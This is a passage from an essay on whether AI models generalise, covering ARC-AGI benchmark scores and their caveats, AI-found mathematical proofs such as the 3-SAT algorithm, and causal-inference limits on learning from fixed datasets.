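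All of these problems except leaked answers have arisen with ARC-AGI, the best-known series of tests of generalisation.

### The first two ARC tests

Chollet released the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 to accompany his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 cells by 30. Each task has its own hidden rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid. The rules involve only concepts such as objects, symmetry and counting. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds for a task in ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds for one in the harder ARC-AGI-2.

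Making language models larger barely raised their scores on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 then scored 76% in late 2024 at an estimated $200 a task, and 88% at $20,000 a task. The following spring, the released version of o3 scored only 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used this as evidence against AGI arriving very soon, because progress on problems that are easy for people seemed slow or non-existent.

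Progress soon sped up. The best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026.

The testers accepted a task for ARC-AGI-2 if at least two people solved it, so they could say that humans can solve 100% of the benchmark. Most people would score lower. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates that, in the set used for commercial models, an average of about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each task solved it, so the average person scored about 53% at best. The same post points out that the rule lets in some tasks that are too hard for nearly everyone. If one person in ten can solve a task and ten people try it, there is a 26% chance that at least two succeed and the task is accepted.

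There is also good evidence that models had practised on similar tasks. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the ARC files' number codes for colours, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. Chollet thinks OpenAI spent tens of millions of dollars on computing in 2025 to train for ARC-AGI-2 on puzzles generated from the public examples, according to an article quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, a forum thread by wjfox and funkervogt. He called this "preemptive brute forcing".

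ARC Prize's 2026 competition also shows how much preparation can raise scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. The entry ran offline and used open-source AI, according to the winning team's announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. A model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. That is close to Opus 4.5's score a year earlier on a different set of tasks, yet nobody would call the small model generally intelligent. A score on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore weak evidence of a system's general ability unless one knows how its developers prepared it.

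### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player is not told the controls, the rules or the goal. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The games test whether the player can work out new rules and new goals together, whereas in the earlier versions the goal was always to fill in a grid.

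The designers tried to prevent the problems of ARC-AGI-2. Only 25 games are public, and these are easier than the 110 private ones and mostly use different mechanics. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. If a single program could play two games and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar. This test is a practical version of the idea behind Chollet's formula for generalisation difficulty, which also compares program lengths.

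Scores depend on how many moves a player makes. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI system takes, the score for the level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

so a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A level that the system doesn't finish scores zero, and the testers stop a model after five times the human number of actions.

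Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two people finished every level. The baseline for each level is the median result among the people who completed it. It was originally the second-best result, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made the scores too sensitive to luck.

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the revised scale. The scale exaggerates the failure, since a model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, and took 3.7 times as many actions as the baseline, would also score 0.5%. *momom2's Shortform*, a critical reading of the paper, compares the method to "p-hacking", because people who fail don't affect the baseline while any inefficiency in a model sharply lowers its score. The comparison is harsh, since the paper states the rules openly and many games had six or more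 solvers. But momom2 is right that "100% for humans" describes a group of people, not a typical person.

### From under 1% to 100%

The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results*, the foundation's other reports and Faisal's article. In the standard setup, a model keeps only its written notes from one move to the next. The adapted setup uses the model developer's own features to keep the model's private reasoning as well, and to condense long histories.

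| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
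| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives a slightly lower standard score for Fable 5.2, 79%.

A standard score of 70.3% probably means that a model roughly matched the baseline on most levels and failed the rest. A model could also get that score by taking about 19% more actions than the baseline on every level, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which the best models play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game.

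The gap between the two setups raises the question of how much help is fair. Before the launch, while studying three public games, researchers at Duke University built software for ARC-AGI-3 that let Opus 4.6 run code to search and process the record of its past moves. The software raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score on another game stayed at 0%. The adapted setup instead uses general features of the developer's own service. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts such general-purpose settings if they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them.

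The adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. It also made GPT-6 Astra's scores depend much less on how long the model was allowed to reason. They ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup, but from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one. The model's main difficulty in the standard setup seems to have been keeping track of what it had worked out. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes.

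In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. But the comparison counts only actions, so a model can reason at length before each move without affecting its score. The human players had about 20 minutes a game and a $5 bonus for each one they solved, which gave them more reason to hurry than to save moves. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, compared with roughly $13 plus any bonus for a person.

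### What produced the rise

Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation because the games are private. Training on similar games is much more plausible, since developers have known the format since ARC Prize released an early version in 2025 and could have built thousands of imitations. Opus 5, the best-studied case, scored nearly four times as much as the previous record-holder, which ARC Prize attributed to better logical reasoning. But on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 only tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3 and improved far less over its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. It stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

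Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data for this genre of game. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a bad result on one game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite its much lower overall score. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole. The two positions are compatible, since the model probably became better at unfamiliar games in general and much better at games like these.

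GPT-6 Astra's result wouldn't be trivial even if the model had practised heavily on imitation games, because it would still have had to discover what each new game required. It did this in about half as many moves as people. But ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, so they don't test whether the same ability works in a messier setting. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argued in April that models reason well only where they have enough knowledge of a field and exact feedback on their answers. Astra's success in games whose rules were new to it is only a partial counterexample, because the games give very clear feedback.

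A model's first score on a new kind of test is the best guide to how far its abilities carry over, because developers have had no time to prepare the model for it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that little of its ability carried over. OpenAI later ran GPT-5.6 Sol with different settings and it scored higher than Opus 5's 30.2%, so part of the gap came from the setup. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027. The first scores on it should be more informative than small gains on the existing tests.

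### Sutskever's claim

In a November 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, the OpenAI co-founder said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever argued that models are like the first student, only more so, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspected that developers choose reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the public tests, to get good scores when they release a model. That would explain why models did so well on tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduced a second one and later brought back the first.

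The ARC results at the time were consistent with this claim, since the best models failed most of ARC-AGI-2 and could hardly play an interactive game. A year later, the claim is too strong for unfamiliar puzzles and games, because the best models now match or outperform ordinary people the first time they see them.

But Sutskever's comparison was about how much practice a learner needs before it can do this, which the ARC scores don't measure. The people who tested the games hadn't trained for them, while a model may have played a vast number of similar ones. The narrow gains from RL in the Guru study and Opus 5's uneven results on Witness are closer to what Sutskever described. A developer could test the claim directly by training a model without any games, then counting how many it has to play before it learns new ones as quickly as a person does.

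## What AI's new mathematical results show about generalisation

An open mathematical problem is more unfamiliar than a new game, because nobody has published an answer for a model to train on. Bouchard's main evidence that models generalise poorly was that none had produced a correct and novel idea in any field. In November 2025, *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* doubted that a millionfold increase in data and computing power would produce the first such idea.

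Even then there were small exceptions. That same month, mathematicians published the results of trying AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on language models, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the system slightly improved the best known solutions to 23 of them, and that an expert might have found any one of these improvements in a few months. The results since September 2026 are much more important.

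### Four results and how AI found them

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September OpenAI proved that it can if a smooth force acts on the fluid. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of AI agents. About 100 agents first solved a related problem for fluids without viscosity, which took some 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents over from other problems, showed them this solution, and passed useful findings between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. Their combined work was equivalent to at most about 100 years of continuous work by a single agent. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician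 who had been using OpenAI's tools on closely related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, raised the possibility that OpenAI had benefited from their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work, but can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

The next result concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem with n yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses. Each clause involves up to three variables and requires at least one of them to have a particular value. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows by at least some fixed factor with each extra variable. OpenAI's model found an algorithm faster than this on 16 October, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*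 reports that Anthropic's model found one the same day. Anthropic says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that its model found the core algorithm with no human input.

In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can speed up certain problems. The Quantum Insider reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

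On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that Alpöge chose the approach, but Claude supplied key steps that he had not fully mastered. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, and independent checks confirmed it the next day.

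These results refute Bouchard's claim about novel ideas. They also came without anything close to a million-fold increase in training. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they grew about fourfold between November 2025 and September 2026. The amount of reasoning used on a single problem grew far more. The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens, 13 million times as many as a 10,000-token answer.

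### What was new in the 3-SAT algorithm

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a good case for judging novelty, because its central idea is fairly easy to isolate and, in Anthropic's version, no person suggested it. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, describes how the method counts the ways of satisfying a formula:

1. The algorithm converts the formula into a network of K nodes, each linked to all the others. Every link carries a string of bits, and every node has a table that gives a number for each combination of strings on its links.
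2. To get the answer, it must multiply together one entry from each table, and add up these products over all possible strings. Doing this directly takes about 2^S steps, where S is the total number of bits on the links.
3. The two nodes on a link must agree about its string. The algorithm rewrites the tests for this agreement, over a set of links, as a sum of terms, some of them negative. Each term is cheap to work out if the nodes are taken in an order that suits it.
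4. It merges groups of nodes within each term, then applies the same method to the smaller network that results.

Each extra level of this method handles the square of the previous number of nodes and divides the exponent per bit by about √2. After j extra levels, log K is 2^j times larger and the exponent per bit is 2^(j/2) times smaller, so the exponent per bit is proportional to 1/√(log K). For a formula with m clauses, the total time is

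2^(O(m/√(log m)))

where O allows for a constant factor. The exponent grows more slowly than m, and a similar bound holds for the number of variables, which is what the hypothesis ruled out.

Researchers already had two main ways to calculate sums like this. They could split the whole sum into simple products, as fast matrix multiplication does, or merge the nodes in one fixed order. The new method splits the sum into parts and merges the nodes in a separate order for each part. Majdoddin shows that this is no faster with three nodes. With four, it takes about N^3.93 steps, where N is the number of possible strings on a link, while both older methods need at least N^4. The improvement is small, but it shows that the model did more than apply either known technique to a new problem.

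The algorithm has no practical use yet. To halve the exponent, the network must grow from a thousand nodes to a trillion. Even with Majdoddin's improvements, and with as many clauses as variables, the algorithm overtakes the best earlier methods only at about 2^420 clauses, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. It also doesn't overturn most of the work that relied on the hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of those results still hold in a very slightly weaker form under an older hypothesis from 1990.

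### Where the ideas came from

Mathematicians recognise many of the ideas in these proofs. The approach to Navier–Stokes came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built flows out of infinitely many layers, each with a finer pattern of motion than the last. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains the basic step. Write the equation as N(u) = f, where u is the flow and f is the outside force. Adding a finer layer v requires an extra force

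g = N(u + v) − N(u)

The layer has to be strong enough to make the flow more violent, while g stays very small. In a shorter post, Tao (2026) explains that the flow becomes more violent mainly because the coarse motion amplifies the fine motion just before the breakdown.

The difficulty is adding up the forces. A ripple of height a and frequency k has an mth derivative of roughly a × k^m. For the total force to be smooth, all its derivatives must stay finite, so the heights must shrink faster than any fixed power of the frequency grows. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa made the force smooth in each layer but not in total. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, both OpenAI and the team of Buckmaster and Alpöge appear to have supplied the missing step. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and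 Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI to prove that a fluid can break down without any outside force. Tao (2026) says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this proof also followed one of the expected routes, which is to compute an approximate solution and then prove that an exact solution lies close to it.

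The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to judge. OpenAI had proved a weaker version in October, and the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found that the proof used many things people had toyed with but never put together. His first impression of the full proof was that it used "completely different ingredients", according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. Tao reports that it seems to draw on the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a large set of results and conjectures that connects number theory with other fields. In March, Tao had expected any proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The full proof may well contain one or the other, but James Maynard, also at Oxford, thinks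 it is too early to say.

Finding a combination that experts had missed for decades is still generalisation, of the kind that Lake and Baroni's small networks failed at. Much human research works this way. Models at two companies found a way to combine the ingredients for the 3-SAT proof on the same day, which suggests that those ingredients were also ready and makes a lucky accident unlikely.

### How much searching can explain

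A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that models reason well in general, because mathematics and theoretical computer science have an enormous literature, have programs that can check answers, and let models make huge numbers of attempts. A model that is usually wrong could do very well under those conditions and badly elsewhere.

There is good evidence that the literature and the number of attempts matter. In August, Anthropic described an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in which Claude tried about 650 ideas that failed. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it drew on decades of research to raise the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Another Claude model found a faster attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, after what Anthropic calls an extensive literature review. OpenAI's agents could read a stored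 copy of the internet while they worked.

But search alone can't explain the results. Suppose the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes were 13 million independent attempts of 10,000 tokens each. For an even chance of at least one success, each attempt would need about a 1 in 19 million chance of finding the proof. A string of 10,000 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a 1 in 10^50,000 chance of matching any particular text of that length. Almost all of the narrowing must therefore come from what the model has learned. The calculation is only a rough illustration, because the real agents built on each other's work.

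A model that succeeds once in 19 million attempts is very valuable if someone can pick out the success, and almost useless otherwise. The same model could therefore do excellent work in mathematics but poor work in economics, where correct answers are harder to identify.

Computer checking may have mattered less during the search than the sceptical account implies. OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes proof before another model spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, and Enter.co reports that OpenAI checked the 3-SAT proof the day after finding it. The agents could run code as they worked, but they seem to have judged for themselves which arguments were promising. They may have learned that judgement from training with verifiable rewards, in which case it might not carry over to subjects where nobody can compute such rewards.

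### Fields without automatic checking

If models now reason well in general, they should also be finding new ideas in subjects such as medicine, economics and history. There is little good evidence on whether they are. In October OpenAI announced a physics result about whether certain quantum field theories can exist, but this was another mathematical proof. Enter.co reports that a group led by the physicist David Gross was to review it.

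The lack of examples elsewhere is weak evidence that models can't produce them. AI companies have an obvious reason to choose problems whose solutions they can prove correct, and good ideas in other fields can take a long time to recognise. In *Terence Tao*, an interview published in March, Patel gives the example of Copernicus, whose theory that the planets circle the sun was at first less accurate than the older one it eventually replaced. A program that scored theories by their predictions would have rejected it. A model could have produced a comparably good idea this year without anyone knowing.

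Better evidence comes from within mathematics, where a program can check whether a proof is valid but not whether a reader will understand it. Models have been much worse at writing up their proofs than at finding them. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof of his and Alpöge's result on fluids without viscosity "the most horrendous I have ever read", according to Quanta Magazine, and the two spent weeks rewriting their proofs. An AI system had found a correct argument but couldn't explain it properly, which fits the sceptical account. The weakness could also be temporary, because developers may not have put much effort into training models to write readable proofs.

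This is a serious weakness in research. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the Exponential Time Hypothesis, says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that the thinking behind a solution is often more valuable than the solution. Mathematicians also value theories that explain why a whole group of statements is true, and Hindustan Times reports that it is still unclear whether AI can build them.

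Evidence about how models handle ordinary but unfamiliar work is no better. *Understanding AI* suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding, but gives no measurements. The closest evidence is from narrower tests, such as Claude Opus 5's mixed results on the Witness games and the inflated scores of models trained with weak judges. Both suggest uneven progress, but neither involved the unreleased models behind the largest mathematical results. Bouchard was wrong about whether language models could have new ideas, but may still be right that they adapt poorly to work where mistakes are hard to detect.

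## What cannot be learned from data someone else collected

Matrice blamed most of the obstacles on models having to learn once from a collected dataset. This combines three conditions: the learner didn't choose the data, the data is finite, and the weights stop changing. A system can avoid one of these conditions but not the others. During reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, but its weights usually stop changing when the developer releases it. A model that updated its weights every night on the day's news would keep learning, but other people would still choose its data.

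In theory, not choosing the data is the most serious of the three, because it can make some questions impossible to answer, however much more data of the same kind is collected.

### Two explanations of the same records

Suppose a hospital treats every severe case of a disease and no mild ones. Its records show that 40% of the severe patients and 80% of the mild ones survive. They don't show what happens to severe patients without treatment or to mild patients with it, so anyone who wants to change the hospital's policy has to guess. The table gives two guesses, and the last two columns assume that half the patients are severe cases.

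| | Severe, treated | Severe, untreated | Mild, treated | Mild, untreated | Survival if all are treated | Survival if none are treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 40% | ? | ? | 80% | ? | ? |
| Treatment helps | 40% | 10% | 90% | 80% | 65% | 45% |
| Treatment harms | 40% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 50% | 70% |

Both causal models fit the records perfectly, but one implies that the hospital should treat everyone and the other that it should treat nobody. Records of another million patients wouldn't help if the hospital kept to its rule. Leaving ten severely ill patients untreated would probably show which model is right, since about one would survive if the treatment helps and about six if it harms. But if the treatment does help, about three more of those patients would die than if all ten had been treated.

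Records without such gaps can also mislead. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary drug. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug saves people with a natural resistance to the disease and kills everyone else. Doctors mostly give it to patients with a symptom that only resistant people have, and the records don't include resistance.

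On these figures, the doctors' actual practice keeps 44% of patients alive. A model that copied the doctors would therefore do much better than one that recommended the drug for everyone because treated patients had done well. Imitation is safer here because it follows the policy that produced the data, but for the same reason it can't show whether another policy would be better.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

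Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish three kinds of question: what usually goes with what, what would happen if someone acted, and what would have happened if someone had acted differently. In symbols, P(survival | drug) is the survival rate among people who happened to take the drug, and P(survival | do(drug)) is the rate if someone gave it to everybody.

The causal hierarchy theorem states that complete answers to one kind of question almost never determine the answers to the next. Here "almost never" means that a causal model picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. Between observing and acting there are no exceptions, because for every causal model there is another that would produce exactly the same observations but in which some action has a different effect. More computing power doesn't help, because the missing information isn't in the data.

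Causal inference from records is still possible, because the theorem applies only to a learner that knows nothing about the causes except what the data shows, and people usually know more. If the hospital had records from before the treatment existed, and the disease hadn't changed, those records would show how many severe patients survive without it. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise say that conclusions about interventions need assumptions that conclusions about associations don't. The practical question for AI is therefore whether a model's data and other knowledge are enough for the actions it will have to choose.

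### Coverage in offline reinforcement learning

Offline RL is the attempt to learn good behaviour from a record of someone else's actions and their results, without trying anything new. Guarantees that it will work depend on coverage. A common way to measure this is

C = the largest value of d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

where d(s, a) is how often a good policy would take action a in situation s, and μ(s, a) is how often the dataset shows that action in that situation. If C is 5, the dataset contains everything the good policy does at no less than a fifth of the frequency. As C grows, the learner needs more data, and if C is infinite the guarantee disappears. In the hospital, a policy of treating nobody would leave severe patients untreated, which the records never show, so C is infinite.

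When the data doesn't cover every action, a learner tends to choose actions because it has overestimated them. Suppose that in some position in a game the usual move is worth 5 points and three untried moves are worth 2 each. A network that has to guess the value of the untried moves might put them at 1, 3 and 7. The learner then picks the move it values at 7 and gets 2. If it could play the game while learning, it would soon discover the mistake and lower its estimate, but a fixed record contains no results for that move, so the estimate stays wrong.

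Remedies include keeping the learner close to actions that appear in the data or making it assume the worst about any others. These prevent disasters, but they stop the learner from finding a good action that nobody in the dataset tried. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) cites theoretical work showing that simple kinds of data coverage may not be enough when the learner has to generalise between situations.

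### Two networks with the same experience

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein linked pairs of kittens so that one walked around and the other was carried along, seeing much the same things. Only the kittens that walked developed normal vision. Ostrovski and colleagues set up a similar experiment, which they call tandem learning, with programs that play Atari games. An active network played the game, and a passive one trained on the same batches of data in the same order. The two networks had the same design but different random starting weights.

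Across 57 games, the passive network generally did much worse. After 100 million steps, the two networks rated different moves as best in more than three quarters of situations. Another version of the experiment started with two copies of a trained network. One copy played without further training, and the other trained on the first copy's games. The second copy started as a good player, but its play quickly got worse in all but the easiest games.

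Further tests suggested that the gap between the two networks came from moves that the active network rarely made. The gap narrowed when the active network played more random moves, which gave the passive network more data on what the rare moves led to. It narrowed greatly, and closed in some games, when the passive network learned to match the active network's estimates instead of working out its own. Extra training on the same data made the passive network worse.

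The gap shrank substantially when just 10–20% of the passive network's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared when half did. A learner can therefore get most of its data from someone else, provided it can also test its own choices.

The experiment's results may not apply to passive learning in general. The networks usually trained on only the most recent million steps, while earlier researchers had got good results from a record of 200 million. Larger records of past play helped in this experiment too, although they mostly delayed the decline. The networks also learned by estimating the value of every move, a method especially vulnerable to bad guesses about untried moves, whereas a language model starts by imitating people.

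### Learning how to experiment by watching

A passive learner could avoid much of the problem if it learned how to find things out. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested this with a simple system of five variables, A to E, in which some variables affected others:

1. The researchers generated a new set of causal links for each round.
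2. An expert program changed each variable in turn and observed what happened to the others.
3. The expert received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used what it had found to choose the best action.
4. A network learned only to imitate the expert's actions.

In the training data, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act for itself in systems where D had the strongest influence on E. It experimented, discovered the new link and used it to earn close to the highest possible rewards. Its choices were much closer to the expert's than to those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E.

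A harder version had ten variables, and a cue showed which five mattered. The network correctly experimented on sets of five that it had never seen the expert test. Lampinen and colleagues also found that a language model with 70 billion weights, trained only to predict text, could apply such strategies to new cases when its input contained a few worked examples with explanations.

These results are compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem. The dataset was full of the expert's experiments, and the network ran its own experiments before it had to use the results. When it could only watch at test time, it didn't have the information it needed. But a model trained on a fixed dataset can still learn about causes it hasn't already seen, although the theorem is often used to argue that it can't. It can learn a method of inquiry from the dataset and apply it later, without changing its weights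 if the results of its experiments fit in its input.

The systems in this study were tiny, and the expert experimented perfectly. Records of human inquiry are messier and often leave out failed attempts. Still, the best models succeed at ARC-AGI-3, where they have to discover a game's rules by trying moves, so models with fixed weights can now experiment in much less artificial settings. Those models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so imitation alone may not have been enough.

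### What an agent must know to cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent which makes nearly the best decisions after a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. They measure "nearly" by regret, the difference between the best possible expected result and the agent's own. When regret is small, a causal model can be recovered from the agent's decisions with errors at most roughly proportional to the regret.

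The proof recovers the model by finding where the agent changes its mind. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to flag patients as high-risk, and missing a patient who gets worse costs nine times as much as a false alarm. The doctor should flag patients when their chance of getting worse is above 10%. Now suppose that an unidentified fraction of the patients on a ward have taken a drug, that 2% of the others get worse, and that a perfect doctor starts flagging everyone once the fraction reaches 20%. If r is the risk for patients who took the drug, then

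0.2 × r + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.1

so r is 42%. The doctor's decisions therefore contain the size of the drug's effect, whether or not the doctor ever states it. With enough questions of this kind, one can recover the whole network of causes that affect the outcome.

Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data can't distinguish between two causal models, no agent can be sure of adapting to all the changes on which the models differ. This limits generalisation regardless of the network's design or training method.

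But the result covers only agents that must decide without further learning, and whose decisions don't alter the environment. A doctor who can run a small trial on the new ward doesn't need to know the answer on arrival, because she can experiment as Lampinen and colleagues' network did with its variables. Coping with fewer kinds of change also requires less causal knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests more generally that different abilities require different degrees of causal knowledge. It proves, for instance, that an agent that optimises only the immediate result of each action doesn't need to learn how its actions change the situation.

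### What text and practice already supply

For language models, the difference between watching and acting is less sharp than the theorem might suggest, because text records many interventions. A clinical trial report describes what happened when researchers assigned a treatment at random. A bug report may record which line a programmer changed and whether the change fixed the fault. If someone had published a trial of the hospital's treatment, a model could read it and fill in the missing columns of the table.

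Sceptics reply that a model which does this is only repeating other people's causal knowledge. Such knowledge is often enough, as when a doctor prescribes an antibiotic without having tested it. But it is not enough when nobody has done the experiment or the results are private. For example, textbooks don't cover what will happen if a particular factory runs its new machine 10% faster.

Reinforcement learning also lets models gather their own data. A model that writes a program and runs it learns the consequences of its choices, including its mistakes. DAgger also trains a model on the situations its own choices lead to, but it needs an expert to label the correct actions. In mathematics and programming, the most advanced models no longer depend on data that someone else chose, at least during reinforcement learning.

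Elsewhere, models usually practise in a simulation, where they can't learn facts that the simulation doesn't contain. A world model learned from recordings, like the one in which Dreamer 4 practised, can be wrong about actions that nobody in the recordings took. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel summarises a related complaint by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, that people provide the environments in which language models practise and so decide which skills the models learn.

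### The "Era of Experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, make the best-known case for moving beyond human data. They argue that AI will soon learn mainly from its own interactions with the world. In mathematics, coding and science, they think developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model. That data also doesn't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. Experience doesn't run out in the same way, and it becomes more useful as the learner improves, because a better player gets into more interesting positions.

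Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton want to extend this to open-ended tasks. Their proposed agents would learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, and would take rewards from measured consequences instead of an expert's opinion of a plan. For example, the reward for a cake recipe would come from people who ate the cake, not from an expert who only read the recipe and predicted whether the cake would be good. A system that learns from the expert's predictions can't discover a recipe that the expert wrongly dismisses.

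Silver and Sutton accept that imitation can reproduce many human skills to a competent level. AGI requires only that level, so their argument matters most for systems more capable than AGI and for skills that people have learned by doing and never written down.

Researchers disagree most sharply about whether language models are a good place to start. Patel argues that they are, because imitation supplies the occasional successes that RL needs, as it did for the language models that won gold at the Olympiad. AlphaZero, which learned without human games, was better than AlphaGo, which started with them, but both were superhuman.

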